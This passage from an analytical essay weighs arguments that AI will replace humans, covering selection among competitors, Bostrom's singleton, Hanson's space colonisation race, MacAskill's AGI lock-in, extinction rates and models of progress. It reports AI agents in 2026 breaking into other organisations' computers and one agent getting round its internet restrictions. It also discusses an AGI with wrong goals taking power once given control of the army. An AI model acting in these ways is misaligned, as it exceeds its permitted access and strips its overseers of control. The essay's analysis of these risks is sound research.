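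He also warns that the parts of a new individual lose much of their independence, and that the founding partner may not end up in charge. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could likewise end up in "an essential but subordinate role", even though they had created their partner. A merger might also never happen, since something that arises inside a lineage can instead become its parasite. Rainey gives the example of some tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, which have escaped the animal they began in and now spread from one animal to another, evolving at their hosts' expense.

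Absorption would count as replacement in only one of the two senses. If people became like mitochondria, they would have lost control of their future but would not have died out. Mitochondria are extremely numerous because cells can't do without them. Moravec's version of joining the machines, however, would leave no biological humans if everyone had the robot surgeon's operation he describes. If people kept the power to change or leave the partnership, a merger wouldn't be replacement in either sense. Rainey calls the whole analysis speculative, and no human-AI combination yet reproduces in the way he requires.

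## Whether competition must continue indefinitely

The fourth premise of the selection argument is that nothing stops the competition before AI systems have displaced humans. AI systems that would take a thousand years to displace humans won't do so if someone ends the competition after a hundred. People often end competition through laws, treaties and monopolies, so a defender of the premise has to explain why they couldn't do so here.

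### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that evolution, though it has produced minds and culture, may not go on producing good things. He describes two ways it could go wrong. In the first, uploads, which are simulated human brains of the kind Moravec imagined, start to outsource parts of their thinking, such as arithmetic, to specialist modules that do them better. Uploads that keep all their faculties lose ground to those that outsource everything, and eventually the economy may consist of efficient modules, none of them conscious. In the second, minds stay conscious, but the fittest do nothing except dull work, because humour, games and friendship no longer help anyone to compete.

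Bostrom fears a rich and clever world with "nobody there to benefit from it". He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such.

He also explains why today's comforts are weak evidence against this. People have fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up, so economies have outgrown populations. An upload could copy itself almost immediately. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while an unrestrained population grows exponentially. Income per head would therefore fall towards subsistence, and anyone who spent much on pleasure would fall behind.

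Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to prevent minds that care only about spreading from arising. Error checking could stop random copying mistakes, but minds also change by learning and by combining parts, and some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. The second is to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that lead worthwhile lives. He doubts that a free market would do enough by itself, partly because each person who wanted such minds to survive could leave the expense to others. But a country that adopted these taxes would become less productive than its rivals, and selection would resume among countries.

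He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors and can prevent challenges from within. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that enforces itself. He defines the term so broadly that his conclusion is nearly true by definition.

Bostrom doesn't claim that either bad scenario is the default, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime permanent. He also doubts that the less efficient side must die out in an open struggle for resources, because intelligent agents, unlike plants and animals, can form alliances. Some agents with worthwhile lives might strike a permanent deal with the eventual winners.

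He also distinguishes between losing everything and keeping what one has while one's share of the total shrinks. Humans who kept the earth while machines filled the galaxy would have lost the competition only in the second, milder sense. Bostrom would still call that a disaster because so many resources would have gone to worse uses, but it wouldn't be replacement if those humans still governed themselves.

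### Whether one defector is enough

Bostrom holds that agents bent on spreading would prevail even if they started as a minority. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the ratio of defectors to everyone else starts at R and grows by a fraction a each year, it reaches 1, which means half the total, after

log(1/R)/log(1 + a) years.

A lineage that starts at one part in a million and gains 5 per cent a year on the rest makes up half the population in about 283 years. At 50 per cent a year, it needs about 34. The lineage's initial rarity gives the rest little protection, because a lineage that started a thousand times more common, at one part in a thousand, would still need 142 years at the slower rate.

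This result depends on the advantage lasting. If the 5 per cent advantage disappeared after a century, the defectors would make up only about one part in 7,600. Some advantages do fade, because a cheat gains most when nearly everyone else is honest, and because rivals can copy a lineage's better way of working without copying anything else about it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that rapid technological change also interrupts selection, because a practice may stop being advantageous before it has spread everywhere. If technology eventually stopped changing, advantageous practices would have time to finish spreading.

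The calculation also leaves out enforcement. If enforcement removes a fraction e of the defectors each year, the ratio is multiplied by (1 + a)(1 − e), so it falls whenever e is greater than a/(1 + a). That threshold is about 4.8 per cent when the advantage is 5 per cent, and about 33 per cent when the advantage is 50 per cent.

| Yearly advantage | Defectors removed each year | What happens to a lineage at one in a million |
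|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Half the total in 283 years |
| 5% | 10% | Its ratio to the rest halves every 12 years |
| 50% | None | Half the total in 34 years |
| 50% | 30% | Half the total in 283 years |
| 50% | 40% | Its ratio to the rest halves every 7 years |

Enforcers don't have to catch every defector, but they do have to remove defectors faster than the advantage of defecting adds them, everywhere and for as long as that advantage exists. This may get harder with time, as it does in clean-ups of self-copying programs. Even one defector could be too many if it could seize power or release a deadly weapon in a single move, but that threat comes from what the defector can do and has little to do with gradual selection.

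### Competition among states and firms

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion essay in Scientific American, applies the argument to countries. It imagines two states run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows more powerful and might conquer the first. It might eventually dispense with its own humans too. The essay advises people to try to stay economically useful.

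How fast the second state pulls ahead depends on the share of output the first spends on people. Suppose that each state would grow by 10 per cent a year if it spent nothing on people, and that growth falls in proportion to that spending. If the first state spends a fifth of its output on people, it grows by 8 per cent a year, and the second doubles in size relative to it every 38 years. If it spends only 1 per cent, it grows by 9.9 per cent, and the same doubling takes about 760 years. An economy that grows much faster than its population can support everyone with an ever smaller share of its output, so the selection against supporting people weakens as it gets richer.

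Conquest is a separate step, because a larger state doesn't always attack and doesn't always win. New ways of life also don't always remove old ones. The Scientific American essay notes that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and expresses the hope that machines, which don't need oxygen or food, might leave the earth to people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the argument in which competition selects among firms, states and cultures. These institutions serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill those roles, competition pushes institutions to rely on it, as Hendrycks argues of companies, and they have less reason to listen to people. A government that got its revenue from AI companies might need its citizens' consent as little as some oil-rich governments do now.

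One reply is that people start out owning the property and holding the votes, and would have AI advisers to warn them. Institutions can also keep inefficient policies for a long time. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer.

This reply is a stronger argument for human survival than for human control. Feeding people may take a small share of a rich state's output, but letting them overrule AI systems could slow down every important decision, and that delay doesn't shrink as the economy grows. The votes may not be secure either. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho examines the possibility that AI able to do what humans can would concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but severe.

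### Competition at the frontier

A world that controlled competition at home might still face it again in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models colonists who settle a star, build up resources, and then launch "seeds", small craft that can found new colonies further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it.

Suppose each colony waits until it can launch 100 seeds, and one in 50 survives the journey, so each colony founds two more on average. A colony that launched sooner, with only 60 seeds, would still found 1.2 on average. Its descendants would reach each new star earlier while still increasing in number, so they would take over the front of the wave. Colonies that launch even sooner would then replace them, and so on until those at the front can't launch any sooner without their line dying out. At that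 point, whatever the first colonists wanted, each colony at the front founds just one successor on average and puts everything else it produces into speed.

Hanson's argument assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process runs long enough for selection to dominate. He calls these assumptions reasonable but not the only reasonable ones. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adds that his colonists travel in short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If they could cross great distances in one flight, there would be few generations, and competition might favour different strategies.

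The size of the advantage also matters in space. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes two hypothetical neighbouring civilisations: the Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians might lose very little speed if they put expansion first at the frontier and built their happy societies behind it.

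Colonists can also win the race outwards without displacing whoever stayed behind. In Hanson's model, few colonists remain far behind the front, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. The wave of colonization can leave lone inhabited star systems like ours surrounded by vast unused resources. Selection at the frontier could therefore determine who gets most of the universe and still leave humans on Earth undisturbed.

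In a later essay on the same subject, Hanson (2008) says that whether competition wins depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

### Whether an order could last

Assadi, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, names three things that could stop competitive pressure from determining the future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. States could coordinate closely enough to ban them together. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each state could ignore its rivals. If none of these happens, the result may be what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, which almost no one would have chosen. Farming spread through this kind of competition. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over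 territory.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards fail, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50 per cent chance of failing, assuming that the others have failed, should put the probability of such a future at 12.5 per cent or more. To put it below 1 per cent, they would need to be about 78 per cent confident that each safeguard would hold. This is a good argument against complacency, but competition can shape the future without replacing humans, just as farming changed how people lived but left them in charge.

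Strong defence is the clearest exception to Bostrom's claim about singletons, because it does not require a single order. In an online discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether good values can survive competition, one commenter put the chance that defenders will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent. The commenter offered this as a rough guess, without a model.

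The most detailed case that an order could last concerns AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do nearly all human work. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises the argument of Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*. Suppose that a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution:

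1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI control over the police and army, or makes every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions haven't drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify the goals of the other's military AI, but nobody can yet read an AI system's goals well enough to do that.

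MacAskill thinks a regime could also begin with much less. Leaders secure enough to last 10 years could use that time to prepare for the next 20, then the next 40. Even with a 10 per cent chance of failure in every period, such a regime would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, because the risk per year falls as each period becomes twice as long as the last.

Hanson isn't persuaded. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a blog post about MacAskill's earlier book, he says that immortality gives an agent neither stable values nor control of the world. Biologists long thought of individual bacteria as immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values, and software deteriorates as it ages. He estimates that even a power that ruled the earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion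 years. The blog Cold Takes takes the prospect of such stability seriously, but its post *Weak point in "most important century"* calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Hanson is right that copying an agent doesn't make it a ruler. His examples of changing values are weaker, because firms and nations change largely when new people take over, which the proposal is designed to prevent. Checking the AGI against a stored original could catch changes in it, but couldn't settle what an old constitution requires in a situation its writers never imagined. Even if the order lasted only a billion years, it would be hard to call that a failure. The proposal remains untested, but the claim that competition *must* continue is true only if lasting order is impossible, and none of these objections shows that it is.

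### An order that excludes humans

Humans might not remain in charge even if competition ended. The steps for preserving a constitution would preserve a bad one equally well. If the AGI in the first step had the wrong goals, humans would lose control when they gave it the army, and no rival would be left to challenge it. MacAskill expects that AI systems that had disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own.

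A human dictator could also use the method. MacAskill notes that most of the beings in such a world would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had designed, so the dictator could design subjects who approved of him. Strong defences that protect a human state from conquest would also protect the dictator, or a state run by AI.

Hanson sees this as a reason to distrust efforts to limit competition. He thinks that values would converge much faster under a central power strong enough to regulate competition than under competition itself, and that MacAskill underrates the danger of such powers. Bostrom's warning about permanent oppression supports the same concern. Much therefore depends on when competition ends. If it ends while people still control the institutions that end it, they may keep their place for a very long time. If it ends because an AI system has won, the selection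 argument's fourth premise becomes false, but too late to help people.

### Restraint in 2026

AI companies' conduct in 2026 gives some support to each side. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Bostrom had predicted this kind of behaviour, writing that powers that expected to lose might cut back costly policies before anyone overtook them.

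Yet both leading companies paused some work that summer, after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI halted further training in September after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Companies can evidently stop for a while when their rivals don't. But a pause of weeks is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lasting advantage, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

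On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working within AI companies, an agreed pace across the industry, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had held back a model.

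On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. An agreement among six companies could be a practical start, because they are far easier to watch than millions of users. But the accord covers no Chinese developer, and NDTV Profit's report *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could therefore break it without legal penalty and keep any advantage it gained.

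## What the history of species says about replacement and rates of change

The species argument assumes only a constant risk that another lineage will replace humans, so it doesn't require a theory of how AI systems compete. Fossils give some support for a constant risk that a species will end, but that risk includes causes other than replacement by another lineage.

### Van Valen's law

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen announced what he called a new evolutionary law. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the durations of 25,000 groups of organisms. He plotted, on a logarithmic scale, the share of groups that survived to each age. The line would get steeper with age if older groups were more likely to die out, and flatten if they were less likely to. Most of his lines were roughly straight, so a group's chance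 of dying out in the next million years hardly depended on its age. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017) recounts that Van Valen had wanted to show that the risk rises with age.

If Van Valen's law holds, a species does not become more likely to go extinct as it gets older. Van Valen explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each species adapts to its rivals, predators and parasites, but these adapt too, so the species never becomes safer from extinction.

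Later tests of the law have had mixed results. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it on individual mammal species and found convincingly straight lines for the six largest orders, which include rodents, carnivores and primates. Humans and their extinct relatives may be an exception, with an extinction risk that rises with a species' age. Žliobaitė warns that this rise could be an illusion, because the fossils are few and researchers may have divided them into too many species.

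Other animals fit less well. Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues studied 145 million years of shark and ray fossils in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays* (2025). Kocáková said in a statement quoted in Nautilus' *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do with a Species' Extinction?* (2025) that a species about 4 million years old was more vulnerable to extinction than one that had lasted 20 million years. According to *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*, dinosaurs showed the opposite pattern in their last 10 million years, when older species died out at higher rates. Before then, age made no difference.

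Even where old groups survive better, they may not have become any tougher. Suppose that half of 100 species have a 50 per cent chance of dying out in each million years and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average risk is 30 per cent at first. After a million years, about 25 fragile species and 45 tough ones remain, and the average risk has dropped to 24 per cent, although no species has changed. The preprint *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to marine animals. In its model, each genus gets a fixed toughness when it appears and random luck at each extinction event. With one adjustable number, the strength of luck, the model closely matched how survival varies with age in the fossil record. Letting toughness grow over time barely improved the fit.

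This gives people a modest reason for optimism, since a lineage that has survived for a long time is more likely to be resilient. But its survival is evidence of resilience only against the kinds of danger it has already faced.

Extinction risk can also be the same for young and old species and still change over time. According to *Decline in extinction rates*, the average rate at which marine families die out seems to have fallen over the past 540 million years, apart from some sharp rises. Van Valen's law applies to species living in similar conditions, so using it to predict the fate of humans requires assuming that future conditions will resemble past ones. That assumption is hard to defend in an argument about the arrival of intelligent machines.

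Mammal species typically last between half a million and a few million years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists estimates from fossils that include 1.8 and 0.4 extinctions per million species-years. If the risk is constant, the average duration is one divided by the rate, so these rates imply averages of about 560,000 years and 2.5 million years. Half of all species would go extinct before reaching 69 per cent of the average duration. Hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) have similar durations, with a median of about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 to 315,000 years, depending on which fossils are counted as members of the species.

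### How species end

A species may disappear from the fossil record because it died out without a successor, for instance after an asteroid impact, because a rival displaced it, or because it gradually changed into a descendant that biologists gave a new name. Johnson (2025) calls the last case pseudoextinction in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*. The species argument depends on displacement, but a count of extinctions can include all three. If humans slowly evolved into something else, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nothing would have taken the future away from people or their descendants.

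Even if the yearly risk of replacement stays constant forever, it doesn't follow that something will eventually replace humans, unless nothing else can end them first. Suppose a species has a yearly chance of 3 in 4 million of dying out without a successor and 1 in 4 million of being replaced by a rival. It will almost certainly end eventually, but it can end only once, so the chance that a rival replaces it is one in four.

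Nobody knows what share of extinctions rivals have caused. Van Valen thought it was large, writing that "no species can ever win and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers" (quoted by Žliobaitė). But his Red Queen hypothesis also covers predators and parasites, which can destroy a species without taking over its way of life. Other biologists put more weight on sudden changes in climate and geography, an idea called the Court Jester. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) reports that research on land mammals of the past 66 million years strongly supports the Red Queen, while some studies of other groups find a mixture of causes. The causes are hard to separate, as they were for South America's predators, which had mostly vanished before their supposed rivals arrived.

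The best precedent for the species argument is what humans did to their own relatives. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that our lineage probably drove some other hominin species to extinction. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* goes further and attributes the elimination of every hominin competitor to modern humans' ability to plan. If so, a population that thought differently displaced others that lived in much the same way, and machines might do likewise. This precedent supports the selection argument's third premise, which is about what cleverer competitors do, but it doesn't establish a rate at which all species are replaced by others.

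### What "eventually" amounts to

The word "eventually" makes the species argument sound stronger than it is. If a species has the same one-in-a-million chance of extinction every year, its chance of dying out is 0.1 per cent over a thousand years and 63 per cent over a million, and it approaches certainty only over many millions of years. The claim that humans will eventually die out is therefore compatible with a 99.9 per cent chance that they survive the next millennium.

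Now suppose that the hazard rate starts a thousand times higher, at one in a thousand, but falls by 1 per cent each year. For small risks like these, the chance of surviving forever is roughly *e* raised to minus the sum of all the yearly risks. They add up to

0.001 + 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.99² + … = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1,

so the chance of never dying out is *e*^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries.

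A falling yearly risk of extinction doesn't always give a species a chance of surviving forever. If the risk is one in a thousand in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million years is still above 98 per cent, and the chance of extinction would take around 10³⁰⁰ years to reach one half.

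| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 1 million years | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one in a million | 99.9% | 37% | 0 |
| One in a thousand, falling by 1% a year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One in a thousand, divided by the number of the year | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The argument therefore holds only if the hazard rate doesn't fall too fast. Any fixed minimum risk would be enough, and a species confined to one planet faces such a minimum because the planet won't last forever. For a species that could spread to other stars or learn to prevent most disasters, a permanent minimum has to be argued for separately. This doesn't make a rapid fall likely. New technologies can raise the hazard rate as well as lower it, and a few dangerous centuries could end the species before the rate starts to fall.

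### The natural risk to humans

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate how high the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes could be by calculating how likely humanity would have been to survive this long at different levels of risk. This method doesn't require a list of every asteroid, volcano and disease. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.

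| Track record | Yearly risk that would give a 1-in-10 chance of lasting this long | Yearly risk that would give a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, widely used date) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is slightly different because it puts an upper limit on the risk that the whole genus *Homo* dies out. Several species of *Homo* disappeared in those 2 million years, but the genus survived because others carried on, so the row gives little evidence of how often one human species displaced another.

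Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If a species takes a very long time to develop science, anyone able to date fossils will look back on a long past, however dangerous that past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the effect of this bias with several models. In the simplest, the ability to do science arises through a single lucky step that could happen at any time, and the bias raises the one-in-a-million limit by a factor of only about 1.2. The effect is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would look back on a short past.

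The objection succeeds only if science can hardly ever develop in much less than 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also compare their limits with the extinction rates of other mammals and with the frequency of disasters. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across, for example, hit the earth about once every 6 million years.

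At a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, the chance of natural extinction in the next century would be about 1 in 8,700. The normal turnover of species therefore doesn't support the expectation that machines will replace people within a few centuries. But the result doesn't show that the risk from machines is low either, because the calculation covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. It excludes new ones such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI.

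Risks that people create can be far larger than natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on the natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's estimate was a guess. Still, we can't conclude from 200,000 years of survival that either is too high.

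### Evolution has no constant speed

Hawking contrasted fast machines with "slow biological evolution", as though evolution had a speed that one could compare with theirs. Biologists do measure such speeds, often in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, in a million years. If a trait goes from size *x*₁ to size *x*₂ in *t* million years, its rate in darwins is

ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)/*t*.

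Suppose a bird's beak gets 1 per cent longer in ten years, which is 0.00001 million years. The rate is 0.00995/0.00001, or about 995 darwins. If this ordinary change continued at the same rate for a million years, the beak's length would multiply by *e*⁹⁹⁵, an absurd number with more than 430 digits.

The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed in the 1980s that this is a general problem. The longer the interval over which biologists measure evolution, the slower it appears. In fossil series the rate is almost exactly inversely proportional to the length of the interval (an exponent of minus one). As *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) explains, the total change over a hundred thousand years is then no larger than over a hundred. A beak that followed this rule would change by about 1 per cent in either case, but its measured rate would be about 100 darwins over the century and 0.1 over the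 longer period. On still longer timescales the exponent moves towards minus one half, so that a period a hundred times as long brings about ten times as much change, as a random walk would.

Biologists disagree about why measured rates of evolution are lower over longer intervals. *Frozen Evolution* favours frequent reversals as the explanation. A beak that grows in wet years and shrinks in dry ones changes quickly from decade to decade but ends up about where it began. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, lists another possible explanation, that the pattern comes partly from how rates are calculated. A rate is a change divided by a time, so a graph of rates against time has time on both axes. Even if the changes were only measurement errors of a constant size, dividing them by longer intervals would produce a downward slope.

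If reversals explain the slope, rapid evolution is real but doesn't keep going in one direction. The slope may reveal little about biology if it instead results from the arithmetic. Either way, nobody can apply a rate from one timescale to another, and there is no single speed of evolution to compare with the speed at which machines improve.

### Whether evolution climbs towards intelligence

A defender of the species argument could drop the claim that evolution proceeds at a constant rate and claim only that it produces ever more intelligent creatures. Machines would then be the next step. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this view mistakes a widening range of complexity for a general trend toward it. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it had room to become more complex but hardly any to become simpler. The maximum complexity of living things could therefore rise over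 time even if evolution didn't favor complexity.

The palaeontologist Daniel McShea called this a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages tend to move in one direction wherever they start. In a simple example of a passive trend, every lineage begins at level 0 and has an equal chance of moving up or down one level at each step, except that none can go below 0. After two steps, a quarter of the lineages are at level 2, a quarter are at level 1 and half are at level 0. The highest level has risen from 0 to 2 and the average from 0 to 0.75, although nothing favoured upward moves.

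McShea proposed ways to tell driven trends from passive ones. In a driven trend, minimum complexity should usually rise along with the maximum, and descendants should usually be more complex than their ancestors. Life as a whole fits the first prediction poorly, because bacteria are still everywhere. Brain size in primates is a closer test of the claim about intelligence. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* finds that brains shrank in some primate lineages and grew in others.

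The lineage that led to modern humans looks more like a driven trend for at least part of its history. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, hominin brain volume rose from 450 cubic centimetres to between 1,350 and 1,500 over about 3 million years. A tripling in 3 million years is an average of only 0.37 darwins, and the growth wasn't steady. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) finds little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change again until 0.7 million, and growth again until about 10,000 years ago. The periods of little change add up to 2 million of the 3.2 million years. Gingerich also estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. A thousand such steps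 in the same direction would have moved the average by 150 standard deviations, so most of them must have cancelled out.

Not every human relative evolved a large brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi*, in southern Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. People tend to describe brain evolution only along the branch that led to modern humans, which makes growth look more typical than it was.

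Even on that branch, brains may have begun to shrink. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports an average braincase volume of 1,499 millilitres for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and a significant reduction since. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* gives the loss as about 10 per cent over the past 10,000 years. Bodies also became smaller, but according to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, the reduction in brain size is larger than this would explain.

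In 2022 the anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data behind a claim that brains had shrunk in the past few thousand years and found no reduction. Skulls from different periods and regions are hard to compare, and 29 is a small sample. A mathematical model of brain growth in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* does produce a decrease, but of only about 20 grams. That decrease occurs about 180,000 years ago, far too early to match the reported one.

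Human brains either shrank or stayed the same size while people invented farming, writing and computers, so brain size is a poor guide to the recent growth in what people can do. Neanderthals are another reason not to rely on it. The ten "classic" and late eastern Neanderthals in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* had an average brain volume of 1,567 millilitres, more than the Upper Palaeolithic *Homo sapiens* who outlasted them.

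## Whether any steady rate of progress must overtake humans

In its simplest form, the progress argument requires only that machines keep getting better, whichever way evolution tends. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016) said in his TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, that the rate of improvement doesn't matter, since "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone." He described two doors. Behind the first, people stop improving their machines for good, which he thought would take something like a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Behind the second, people keep improving their machines and eventually build ones smarter than themselves.

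Elon Musk used the same form of reasoning in 2016 to argue that people probably live in a computer simulation. He said that video games had gone from two rectangles and a dot to photorealism in forty years. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk*, he added that if you assume "any rate of improvement at all", games will become indistinguishable from reality, even if progress becomes a thousand times slower. In both arguments, something keeps improving toward a fixed target, so it must eventually get there.

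Musk also suggested looking 10,000 years ahead. At a thousandth of today's pace, 10,000 years would bring only as much improvement as ten years at today's pace. That may be enough for video games but wouldn't be enough for every target.

### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Suppose machines score 60 on some scale of ability and humans score 100. Machines would catch up in eight years if they gained 5 points a year, and in 8,000 years if they gained 0.005. Harris and Musk are right that any constant gain above zero is enough, given unlimited time.

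Machines can improve every year without improving by the same amount each year. Suppose humans score 100 and machines start at 60, gain 10 points in the first year, and then gain 20 per cent less each year than the year before. The gains add up to 10/0.2 = 50, so machines pass 100 in the eighth year and level off towards 110. If each gain is instead 30 per cent smaller than the last, the gains add up to 10/0.3, or about 33, so machines keep improving every year but level off towards 93 and never reach 100.

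| Yearly gain | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 100 | None |
| 10, shrinking by 20% a year | 70 | 78 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 101.6 | 110 |
| 10, shrinking by 30% a year | 70 | 77 | 81.9 | 87.7 | 91.4 | 93.3 |

After two years the two shrinking series are only one point apart, and most tests would be too noisy to detect the difference. The series that never reaches 100 is ahead of the steady one for the first five years. A few years of fast progress are therefore poor evidence that machines will reach 100.

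But shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If machines start at 60 points and gain 10 in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, they pass 100 in the 31st year and eventually pass any higher score. So a defender of the progress argument only has to show that gains don't shrink too fast.

Harris's second door therefore covers two possibilities, since machines that keep improving could overtake humans or fall short forever. He also assumes that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence, but the series in the example would level off at 93.3 even if a score of 10,000 were possible, because of how its gains shrink. His better reply is that people value intelligence so highly that they would look for a new method when the gains from the old one became small. In the example, if a new method restored the first year's gain of 10 points after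 year eight, machines would pass 100 in year nine. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a claim about how often people find new methods, which "any progress is enough" was supposed to make unnecessary.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, discusses the same problem for the idea that machines smarter than people will design still smarter ones. He imagines a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that allows only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. An endless sequence of such generations would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns a serious obstacle but thinks the increases are more likely to grow. He argues that small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design, giving the example that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person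 designs nothing of importance.

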